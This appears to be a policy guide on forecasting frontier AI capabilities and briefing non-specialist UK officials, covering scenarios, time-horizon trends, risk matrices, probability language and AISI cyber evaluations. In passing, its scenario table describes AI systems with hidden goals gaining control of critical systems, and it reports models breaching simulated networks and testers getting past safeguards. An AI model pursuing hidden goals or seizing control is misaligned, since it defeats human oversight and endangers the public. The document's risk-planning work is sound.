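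| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Organisations give AI little autonomy, and defences contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones, spreading both economic gains and the means of attack |
| Augmented Growth | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most work, allies agree on safety standards, and the economy booms |
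| Transformation Economy | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | AI displaces many office workers, and most of the profits go overseas |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The US and China race each other, and AI systems with hidden goals gain control of critical systems |

None of the scenarios includes action by the British government, so officials can add a policy and ask how it would fare in each. GO-Science reports that departments have used the earlier set to stress-test policies. Suppose a health department plans to run hospital administration on one American company's model. In Augmented Growth, the plan works well. In Transformation Economy, the hospitals depend on a foreign supplier with great bargaining power. In Open Frontier, cheaper models are available, but attacks on hospitals are more common. The department could keep the plan but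 insist on the right to change supplier and a way to work offline.

GO-Science chose not to estimate how likely each scenario is. Probabilities might lead officials to prepare only for the most likely one, but without them a department with a limited budget has little guidance on where to spend it. The department may treat all five scenarios as equally likely, though nobody has claimed that they are.

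Scenarios also fail when the future falls outside the range they cover. By late 2026, the slowest and fastest scenarios in this set both looked slow. At the set's lowest level of capability, AI supports scientific discoveries but cannot drive breakthroughs by itself. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous questions in mathematics, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Two of the five scenarios therefore describe a 2030 in which AI is less capable at mathematics than it was in 2026.

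At the other end, in the Take-Off scenario, AI overtakes experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. Lifland and colleagues estimate a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A department whose protective measures take years to build should add a sixth scenario in which AI reaches that level in 2027.

Publication can add to the delay. GO-Science's earlier set of scenarios, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, dates from 2023 but came out in April 2025. A short annual update to the capability section would keep a set of scenarios usable without a full rewrite.

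Other governments have done similar work. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote four scenarios for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. The scenarios ranged from stalled to accelerated progress, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* drew on them. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a workshop on scenarios for national security, summarised in *AI National Security Scenarios* by Cass-Beggs and da Mota.

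### Whether AI will speed up its own progress

The hardest uncertainty in all four methods is whether AI that helps with AI research will keep speeding up progress. Small changes in the doubling time have a large effect over time. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, a time horizon grows about 100-fold in two years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it grows about 1,400-fold, and if each takes 10% more, it grows about 40-fold.

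After one year, however, the three paths give growth of roughly 14-fold, 10-fold and 8-fold, so a factor-of-two error in a single measurement could hide the difference. A government that waits for a clear bend in the time-horizon chart could therefore lose a year or more.

The argument that AI progress will speed up starts with METR's evidence that it has already begun to do so at Anthropic, with no clear bottleneck ahead. Better models do more of the research, which produces better models sooner. Lifland and colleagues also found the outlook alarming without any further acceleration. If AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run, keeps improving at its recent pace, they found that this alone would probably produce an AI better than the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027. Several other simple methods gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Those methods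 share some evidence, including METR's report and Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

The strongest argument on the other side is that research goes only as fast as its slowest part. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the other 20% at their old speed, research would go only five times as fast. The remaining part may be judgement, such as choosing a research direction. Newsroom America reported that judgement is harder to train, partly because success can be slow to confirm. Experiments also need computing power, and having cleverer researchers does not by itself give a company more of it. Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic suggests that this constraint is real.

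Shortages of electricity and chips could also slow progress, even if AI designed better models every week, because power stations and chip factories take years to build. A loss of investor confidence could slow it more suddenly. In Slow Burn, one of GO-Science's two slow scenarios, progress slows after 2028 because computing power and specialised data run short, and a market correction leads developers to focus on selling the models they already have. In the other, Open Frontier, conflict between countries disrupts the supply of chips.

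Governments or companies could also deliberately slow AI development. Olson (2026) reports that leading AI scientists warned in September 2026 that the "window for action may close" once AI began improving itself. Lifland and colleagues assumed in their forecast that nobody would slow AI substantially, but argued that somebody should. If they persuade governments to act, their forecast dates will be too early. Analysts should therefore give ministers two labelled forecasts, one assuming current policies and one assuming a slowdown.

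The case for continued rapid progress is stronger for the next year or so, because it depends only on the present pace continuing. To project further ahead, a team needs evidence on the disputed points. Two useful measures are whether models get better at choosing research directions, and whether a company's progress keeps accelerating even when growth in its computing power for experiments does not.

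### How forecasts have fared

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. According to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, Kokotajlo later wrote that progress seemed "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and moved his forecast for autonomous AI research to the early 2030s. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 10 November, every forecaster who wrote the group's update said that AI better than the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

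Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

Many other forecasts were too slow, especially those about test scores. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of results:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
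|---|---|---|
| First Millennium Prize problem or similar solved by AI | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | Solution published in September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Three hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

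Superforecasters were among the slowest. Todd blames some of his own wrong forecasts on choosing a rate between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. That is usually a sensible response to uncertainty, but the faster trend continued.

Forecasts whose dates were too early were mostly about how AI would be used. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks well-known predictions. By September it had settled five and judged four of them wrong, including predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so its sample makes forecasters look worse than they are. Some of these predictions were early rather than wrong. Todd found that events AI company leaders expected within six months usually took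 six to eighteen months.

*hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra's scoring of ten forecasts for the year, shows errors in both directions. By August, AI had solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad and beaten a Pokémon game, but it was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests, which Cotra had given a 20% chance by December. Overall, AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than predicted, though Cotra noted that easily specified tasks also tend to be easier for AI.

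Forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that six milestones in an earlier survey of AI experts came sooner than expected and six came later. A forecaster who moved every date earlier after the surprises of 2026 could overcorrect. Forecasts of economic effects need particular care, since most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now.

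### Combining the methods into a range

A team can combine methods by using each one to estimate the probability that a capability will arrive by each of several dates, then taking a weighted average. The example below is for a public model reaching a 50% time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. Reaching that from 27 hours in November 2026 takes 2.6 doublings. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 160 hours in late August 2027, and if it doubles every 6.5 months, in April 2028. The probabilities in the trend row are spread around those dates, and those in the other two rows are invented.

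| Method | Weight | By mid-2027 | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 40% | 25% | 60% | 85% | 95% |
| Input model | 30% | 15% | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Pooled judgement | 30% | 5% | 15% | 35% | 65% |
| Weighted average | | 16% | 41% | 66% | 85% |

For the end of 2027, the calculation is 0.4 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.3 × 15, or about 41%. Interpolating between the columns, the team would report a 20% chance by about August 2027, a 50% chance by about May 2028 and an 80% chance by mid-2030. Scenarios have no probabilities to average, so the team would use them to look for events that all three methods leave out, such as a war that cuts off the supply of chips.

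The weights are a judgement, so the team should write them down with its reasons before it sees the results. It should also test other weights. If pooled judgement gets half the weight and the other two share the rest equally, the even-chance date moves to about September 2028, but the chance by the end of 2027 is still about a third. If a decision would be the same under both sets of weights, the team doesn't need to settle which set is right.

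A planner who hears only "May 2028" misses most of this information. Suppose a protective measure takes 14 months and work starts in December 2026. It will be ready in February 2028, three months before that date, but there is more than a 40% chance that the capability will arrive first.

A single forecast date can also be ambiguous, because it may be the most likely year or the median. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. AI cannot arrive in the past but might take decades, and those late possibilities make the median later without changing the most likely year. A department that had planned from the start for a substantial chance of 2027 would have had much less to change than one that took 2027 as a firm prediction, relaxed when the dates moved to the 2030s and hurried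 again in November 2026.

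## Briefing officials who are not specialists

Suppose a team has forecast a 20% chance that a capability arrives by August 2027, a 50% chance by May 2028 and an 80% chance by mid-2030. The minister who has to act on this forecast probably has no technical training and may spend five minutes on it between meetings. Other readers have more time and different needs, so a team usually makes several products from the same evidence. The times below are rough guides.

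| Product | Purpose | Main readers | Time they have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid note | Explain what a new model or test result changes | Ministers and their private offices | A few minutes, often on the day of the news |
| Risk matrix | Compare AI risks with one another on a common scale | Officials who set priorities across departments | Ten minutes at each update |
| Longer assessment | Set out the evidence, rival explanations and a forecast | Policy leads and intelligence analysts | An hour or more |
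| Live demonstration | Show what a model can do | Ministers and heads of departments | 15 to 30 minutes |
| Tabletop exercise | Find out who would decide what in a crisis | The officials who would handle one | Half a day |
| Public report | Give Parliament, companies and the press the same facts | Anyone | Minutes for the summary, hours for the rest |

The most useful point in a rapid note is often that the new model does not change the team's earlier advice. A minister who has just read an alarming headline needs to know whether that advice still holds more than they need a list of scores. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires a similar comparison from US intelligence analysts, who must explain how a major judgement compares with those they have already published.

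Reports published on a fixed schedule go out of date between issues, so rapid notes have to cover developments in the meantime. The AI Security Institute's job advert *AI Risk Analysis Lead* describes a team of up to three analysts who would answer officials' queries and produce a quarterly report on emerging risks, their likelihood and their impact. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by nearly 80% from one quarterly issue to the next.

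A live demonstration makes a capability hard to dismiss. A minister who watches a model break into a copy of a government website will remember it much longer than a percentage. But that lasting impression can be misleading, because the team presenting it will naturally pick a task that works. The team should tell the audience how many rehearsals failed, how much help the model had, and whether a skilled person could already do the same with ordinary tools.

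In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an invented crisis as an organiser gives them updates. For example, hospital booking systems might fail on a Friday evening, and an AI company might report that somebody used its model in the attack. Participants have to say whom they would call and what legal powers they would use. The exercise can reveal a missing phone number or a power that two departments each thought the other held. It does not show how likely the crisis is, because the organisers made up the scenario.

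### Risk matrices and their faults

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. British officials use one in the National Risk Register, the public list of the main dangers facing the country. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, departments take a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk, estimate how likely it is to happen within a set period, and convert that likelihood into a score from 1 to 5. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious acts such as cyberattacks. For malicious acts, assessors weigh attackers' intent against their capability. Departments score impact separately, and the two scores determine where the risk goes on the grid.

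Most public information about AISI's own matrix comes from the institute's advert for a head of Insights. AISI wanted the matrix to become a "cornerstone product" for AI policy across Whitehall, and asked the new head to improve its rigour, usability and impact. That suggests departments were not yet relying on it as much as AISI hoped. The advert does not list the matrix's risks or describe its scales, so outsiders can't tell whether it avoids the usual faults.

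One fault of risk ratings is that their bands can be coarse. Hampshire PCC's *Guidance on risk assessment and rating* (2016), written for the office of a local police commissioner, gives the top probability score to anything more than 50% likely, so a risk that rose from 55% to 95% would keep the same score.

Scoring risks for likelihood and impact can also create false precision. Officials often multiply the two scores and rank risks by the result, although each score only puts risks in order of likelihood or impact. Suppose a likelihood score of 5 means more than 50%, a likelihood score of 4 means 25% to 50%, and an impact score of 4 means a loss of between £100 million and £1 billion. A 51% chance of losing £110 million scores 20. A 49% chance of losing £950 million scores only 16, although its expected loss is about eight times as large (£466 million against £56 million).

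For AI, the most serious fault of a risk matrix is that it doesn't show how fast a risk is changing. Suppose two equally severe risks each have a 20% chance of happening within two years. The first has a steady chance of about 11% a year. The second has a 2% chance in the first year and 18% in the second, and its chance is still rising. Both get the same score, but the second leaves officials a year to prepare and will be far worse by the time they next review it. The worst case can also change, since a scenario based on last year's models may understate what this year's models can do.

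A team can fix much of this and still keep the grid, which busy readers like. It can print the estimated percentage likelihood and loss beside each score, add an arrow to show whether the risk is rising or falling, and give the date by which it expects the risk to move to a higher band.

### Words for probability

Most briefings express likelihood in words. British intelligence assessors follow a "probability yardstick" so that they all use these words in the same way. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the yardstick. American analysts use the scale in the standards of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

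| UK term | UK range | US term | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% | Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | About 55–75% | Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
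| Highly likely | About 80–90% | Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

The British and American scales look alike, but their differences can cause confusion between allies. A 40% chance is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale and "unlikely" on the American one. The British scale also has small gaps between its bands, and an exactly even chance falls into one. This makes the scale awkward to use for AI forecasts, which often give the date by which a capability is 50% likely to arrive.

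Other official bodies define "likely" differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three scales, on which the word means 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% for the UN's climate panel (the IPCC) and 60–90% for NATO.

The British guidance recommends words over numbers for expressing probability because a figure such as 55% can look more exact than the evidence behind it, and most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data. This argument is weaker for AI, because a forecast that extends a measured trend does come from data. A team that reports its 41% estimate as "a realistic possibility" gives officials less information than it has.

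British and American intelligence analysts separate likelihood from confidence, which reflects the quality of the evidence. An analyst might think an event 60% likely on the strength of ten sound studies or of one rumour. British assessors rate their confidence high, moderate or low after considering the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also explain where the remaining doubt comes from. The American rules forbid putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. The rules followed a serious failure, the October 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University.

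Judgements about AI will often warrant only low confidence, even when the test data are good, because the field changes so much. A minister may hear "low confidence" as "ignore this", so the supporting statement should say what could change the judgement and how soon.

### How readers understand the words

Readers of a report can take "likely" to mean very different probabilities. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes evidence that each person interprets the word fairly consistently over time, but that people differ from one another. One reader might take it to mean at least a 50% chance, another at least 75%. Some studies in the review found that the same person's interpretation also changes with context.

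*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an official scale helps. The study gave 924 members of the public eight statements from US intelligence reports, such as one that the situation in Afghanistan would very likely keep deteriorating. Participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the percentage the reports' writers meant. One group saw only the words. A second could click through to a table of the official ranges, a third could see the range by moving the mouse over the phrase, and a fourth saw it in brackets in the sentence.

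With words alone, answers agreed with the official meaning 32% of the time on average. Brackets raised the figure to 66%. The other two formats gave no clear improvement, perhaps because people didn't use them. In a pilot, only four of twelve people noticed the mouse-over feature. In an earlier experiment by Budescu and colleagues, on statements about climate change, participants opened the linked table one time in eight. Brackets also helped in that experiment, but less, raising consistency from 27% to 40%, perhaps partly because the climate scale's categories overlap, so that a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

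A glossary at the back of a briefing is almost useless. The number needs to appear beside the word every time, as in "likely (55–75%)", and even then about half of the misunderstanding may remain. In a 2019 experiment, Wintle and colleagues found that participants did worst with "unlikely", which is a problem because many frontier AI risks are improbable but severe. The participants were volunteers, more than half of them Australian, and ministers might do better with practice.

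Some practitioners think the official scales require too much precision. A former analyst argues in The Cipher Brief that no one can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points, and reports that very few of the thousands of assessments they worked on used the US framework. The first complaint overstates the problem, as only the two end bands are that narrow. The second is more worrying, because if analysts write "likely" without consulting the scale, putting the official range in brackets will give readers a number the analysts didn't intend.

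Officials are also too confident in their own estimates. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and found that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to expecting things that did not happen. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. A strategic awareness team could train its own analysts and the officials it briefs in the same way, at almost no cost.

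### The International AI Safety Report

A team can base some of its briefings on the International AI Safety Report, the main shared summary of the science, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. In the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), more than thirty writers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio summarise what researchers know about general-purpose AI and its risks. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A later draft went to companies, civil society groups and a panel of experts nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The writers had the final say over the text, and the report does not recommend policies.

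The document has many contributors, so in places it simply notes that experts disagree and outlines the positions, for example on whether shortages of energy and good data will slow AI after 2030. It presents the OECD's four scenarios for the path to 2030 without choosing among them.

Giving officials each group's forecast is more useful than telling them that "experts disagree". Forecasters estimated the chance that as much AI progress as occurred between 2018 and 2024 would soon happen within two years. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. A minister told only that experts disagree might assume that one group thinks the idea absurd, but few governments would ignore even an 8% chance of a flood or a pandemic. The British yardstick for putting probabilities into words would also hide this, because it classes 20% as "highly unlikely".

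The report goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition uses evidence published before December 2025, and Bengio and colleagues include it among reviews that are "static snapshots" of a fast-moving field. It projected that, if the trend continued, AI would complete software projects lasting several hours with 80% reliability by 2027 or 2028. METR's estimate of the task length AI can handle with that reliability reached three hours in April 2026, two months after the report was published. The experts it cited gave an even chance that AI would score 55% on FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2027, but by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra was scoring 98% on the benchmark's hardest problems.

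After the first edition, in January 2025, Bengio's team added short "Key Updates" on the subjects that had changed most. The first update covered capabilities and their implications for risk (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). In its foreword, Bengio wrote that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". The second update covered safeguards and risk management and came out on 25 November, according to the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025).

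The updates helped less than they might have because of their timing. Officials had only the January text until October, nine months later, and then two updates and a new edition arrived within about four months. It would be better to publish updates in response to events, such as a measured doubling time outside the last edition's range.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, credited the project with achieving a lot in a short time but also criticized its narrow scope, limited set of stakeholders and short mandate. The mandate has since been extended, but the scope has narrowed further, with the 2026 edition dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to concentrate on risks at the frontier, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN scientific panel.

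The UN scientific panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 covering seven areas, including human rights, child safety and the economy (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The panel warned that policymakers need scientific evidence, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

Officials should be careful about treating these documents as independent confirmation of one another, because the same people and organizations are involved in several of them. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel. AISI provides part of the safety report's secretariat, so a finding that appears in both the report and AISI's briefings may come from a single source. The United States commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back it, which makes the report less useful in talks with the government that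 matters most to frontier AI. A national team can best use the report as agreed background, and has to cover the current position in its own notes.

### The cautious framing of the Trends Report

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025. In the press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government was careful to describe the findings as results from controlled tests, not as a prediction or an assessment of AI's real-world risks. The report was also not meant to recommend policy.

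This caution had advantages. Laboratory tests cannot support a claim about how many companies criminals will attack, and AISI would have lost credibility by making one. A forecast would soon have been out of date, because AISI's eight-month doubling time for cyber tasks held only until February. Leaving out policy also made it easier for companies to keep cooperating and for ministers to publish the findings without committing themselves to anything.

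Readers want to know what will happen and how much to worry, and they will work out an answer if the report does not give one. Readers who see a doubling time are likely to extend the curve. The press release put its caveat near the end, after a list of striking results. It also described "huge strides" in safeguards, although AISI had found a way past the protections of every system it tested. Computer Weekly's headline, *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, is accurate but could leave a busy official thinking that the problem is shrinking.

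The caution also fits poorly with the government's plans for the report, which the UK's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) promised would inform policy decisions. Somebody therefore had to turn the test results into a view of future risk. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, which is good advice for the private version. A team can publish the measurements with their limits and, on the same day, send ministers an assessment of what is likely to follow. It can write directly to the head of government about the most serious findings, as AISI did in November 2026.

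### One result, written badly and well

AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra on the simulated network called Zero Energy is a good subject for a rapid note, because it is serious and easy to get wrong. A bad note to a minister might read:

> AI can now hack a company in five hours. GPT-6.2 Astra obtained the domain administrator's password hash in every attempt at Zero Energy, a cyber test range, using a median of 73 million tokens. Several caveats apply, but critical infrastructure could be affected. Ministers may wish to note that the situation is changing quickly.

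The first sentence omits that five hours was the fastest run and that the company was fictional. The second sentence is accurate but means nothing to most ministers, and "100%" obscures the fact that there were only twelve attempts. The caveats, which determine how worried the minister should be, are missing. "Possible" and "could" are too vague for anyone to judge later whether the warning was right, and the British guidance specifically criticises such phrasing. The writer doesn't ask for a decision in the last sentence, so probably won't get one.

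A better note takes the same number of sentences:

> In tests published on 1 December, an OpenAI model took control of the research systems in a simulated company network in all twelve attempts, at a typical cost of $168. This does not show that it could do the same to a hospital, because the model started inside the network, nobody was watching for intruders, and the company's usual safeguards were off. We have high confidence in the test result but low confidence in how far it applies to well-monitored networks. It is likely (55–75%) that anyone will be able to download a similarly skilled model by the end of June 2027, which would put hospitals that do not monitor their networks at much greater risk. We need a decision by 18 December on whether to fund monitoring at the 40 hospitals without it, because installation takes six months.

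The hospitals and the installation time are invented. The probability is also illustrative, but it is based on the four-to-seven-month lag between closed and open-weight models on cyber tasks. The deadline follows from the date in the fourth sentence, because work started much after Christmas would finish after the model is likely to be available. Confidence and likelihood are in separate sentences, as the American rules require.

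The note also separates what AISI observed from what the team infers. The UK government's common standards for analysts include a similar separation, between judgements based on information and those based only on assumptions. The note's main assumption is that the gap between closed and open-weight models will stay about the same. If the gap widens, the team can tell the minister exactly which sentence in the note has changed.

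Five sentences can't cover everything, so a second page should explain the router mistake that helped the models, Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra failed against fully hardened targets, and the reasoning behind the 55–75% figure. The minister may never read that page, but an adviser will, and the finance ministry should read it before paying for 40 hospitals.

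## Deciding what to prepare and when

Officials have to start a protective measure when it would take longer to put in place than the warning time they can rely on. The deadline in the hospital note was 18 December because monitoring takes six months to install and the threat was likely to arrive by the end of June.

Officials can rely on less warning time than they expect. In the earlier example forecast, a capability had a 20% chance of arriving by August 2027 and a 50% chance by May 2028. In December 2026, officials would therefore expect 17 months of warning, but a department that accepts at most a 20% chance of being late would have only eight months to prepare.

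Flood planners use the same reasoning. A chart in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, a paper on the Thames Estuary, plots an indicator such as sea level against time. The planners mark the level at which they must have new defences, then count back the years needed for planning and construction to find the decision point. Because the predicted sea level is uncertain, they also mark an earlier decision point in case the sea rises faster.

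Suppose a dangerous AI ability requires a time horizon eight times as long as today's, which is three doublings away. It would arrive in 24 months if the doubling time is eight months, in 15 months if it is five, and in about 11 months if it is 3.6. If a defence takes 18 months to prepare, work on it can wait six months in the first case. In the other two, work has to start now and will still finish three and about seven months late, respectively.

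An ability that is n doublings away arrives after n × d months, where d is the doubling time. A defence that takes L months to prepare has to start now if d is no more than L/n, which is six months in this example. Estimates of d for recent models run from 3.6 to 5.7 months, so officials can decide without settling which is right. But nobody knows exactly how long a model's time horizon must be for the model to be dangerous. If the ability is four doublings away instead of three, the threshold falls to 4.5 months, and whether to start now depends on which estimate is right.

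Many real lead times are longer than 18 months. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) describes an energy-sector cyber security strategy, published in June 2026, that has a four-year roadmap. Over four years, even an eight-month doubling time produces a 64-fold increase. When a full defence cannot be ready in time, officials should look for parts of it that can be. For example, an electricity company that needs four years to replace old control equipment may be able to shut off unnecessary remote access within weeks.

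### How soon anyone can download the ability

These arrival dates are for the best closed models. An attacker whom the developers refuse to serve may have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up, which gives defenders some extra time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that catching up takes four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

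For each open-weight model, AISI looked for an earlier closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases. It used 70 short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as two closed models from February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, at all four levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, was five months behind.

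The seven-month figure comes from AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous November. AISI considered this result weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it had only a few such simulations. It is also hard to tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan.

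Other estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of cyber ability and a newer model, GLM-5.3. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that the gap had "broadly held". The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On three new simulated networks, the model performed about as well as a closed model from June.

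Adding four to seven months to the arrival dates changes the result for the 18-month defence:

| Doubling time | Closed model has the ability | Open-weight model has it | Defence started now, against the open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | After 24 months | After 28–31 months | 10–13 months early |
| 5 months | After 15 months | After 19–22 months | 1–4 months early |
| 3.6 months | After 11 months | After 15–18 months | Up to 3 months late |

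AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed models. A bank with such access can search its own software for flaws and fix them before criminals have an equally capable tool without safeguards. That tool may also be cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model was less capable on that test.

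The lag is an uncertain buffer because it is estimated from only a few models, and a single release could shorten it. AISI also thought it had slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune its set-up to them. The lag also depends on what counts as catching up. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported that Kimi K3, whose weights were due later that month, had completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, about three months after Claude Mythos Preview first completed it. But the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten, and Kimi K3 wrote no exploit that gave it full control of a target in 41 tasks, while the leading models averaged 20.

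Government procedure also takes up part of the lag. If the lag is four to seven months, testers need a month to assess a new closed model and ministers take two months to respond, one to four months remain for the work itself. The lag gives no protection against someone who steals a closed model's weights, gets past its safeguards or works for a state with a strong model of its own, so a department that faces such attackers should plan around the closed model's date.

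### Low-regret measures and triggers

Low-regret measures are the easiest to start under this uncertainty. *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks* (Galvin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, recommended better security practices, better software, faster responses to threats and more sharing of information about them. All four would be useful even if AI progress stopped, because hackers already attack hospitals and banks. A department can test a proposed measure by asking whether it would regret the spending in any of GO-Science's scenarios. Low-regret measures still take money and staff time, and they may not be enough against a much more capable attacker.

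For measures that are too expensive to start on weak evidence, officials can set a trigger. A good one states the test, the score, who runs the test, who must act and what they must do. "When AI becomes a serious threat to water supplies" is too vague, because people would argue about whether it had happened. "When AISI finds that an open-weight model completes the 32-step attack in three of ten runs" would avoid that argument, as long as the document also says what happens next. The number of runs matters because Kimi K3's single success would have set off a trigger that said only "completes the attack".

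The trigger must also go off early enough for the defence to be ready in time. If the defence takes 18 months to prepare and time horizons double every 3.6 months, they will double five times during the preparation, so officials must set the trigger at one thirty-second of the dangerous level. If the danger begins at a time horizon of 160 hours, the trigger belongs at five hours. A model with a five-hour horizon will look fairly harmless, and ministers will be tempted to wait. The best public models had passed five hours by late 2026, so a government that had chosen these numbers would already be behind.

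Triggers can fail in several ways:

- A model crosses the line before anyone has agreed what follows. Departments then begin the debate about money and responsibility that the trigger was meant to settle.
- Nobody has the power to carry out the decision. In November 2026, Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, listed a "power to stop" among the gaps in the country's arrangements. Without that power, a trigger for halting a release leaves ministers asking the developer for a favour.
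- The test becomes too easy or the testers replace it, so the agreed score no longer means what it did.
- The result is too close to the line to call, like Anthropic's private estimate of its research speed-up in August 2026.
- Repeated false alarms teach officials to ignore the trigger.

A fallback date deals with some of these problems. If nobody has run the test by the end of March, for example, the review goes ahead anyway. Officials can also require a review when the upper end of an estimate is above the line but the lower end is still below it.

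### Plans that change course

An adaptive plan links several triggers to different courses of action. Britain's best-known example is the plan to protect London from the sea. The Thames Barrier and its gates were designed to last 60 years, based on climate assumptions from the early 1970s. The German development agency GIZ (2024) reports that a major change to the Thames defences would take an estimated 20 to 30 years. Planners therefore could not wait until they knew how far the sea would rise, but building for the worst case at once might have wasted a lot of money.

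The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, launched in 2012, instead keeps several options open and sets dates for choosing between them. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* explains that every five years officials check the latest sea level projections and indicators such as the condition of the defences and the number of homes at risk. They update the whole plan every ten years. If projections rise significantly, they can switch to another way of managing the risk, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021).

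The first full update, the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, brought forward the deadline for upgrading defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also moved the decision on the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040, so that the chosen option can be working by 2070. In 2012 planners had favoured two options, but new estimates of costs and benefits showed much smaller differences between the alternatives, so planners kept them all open.

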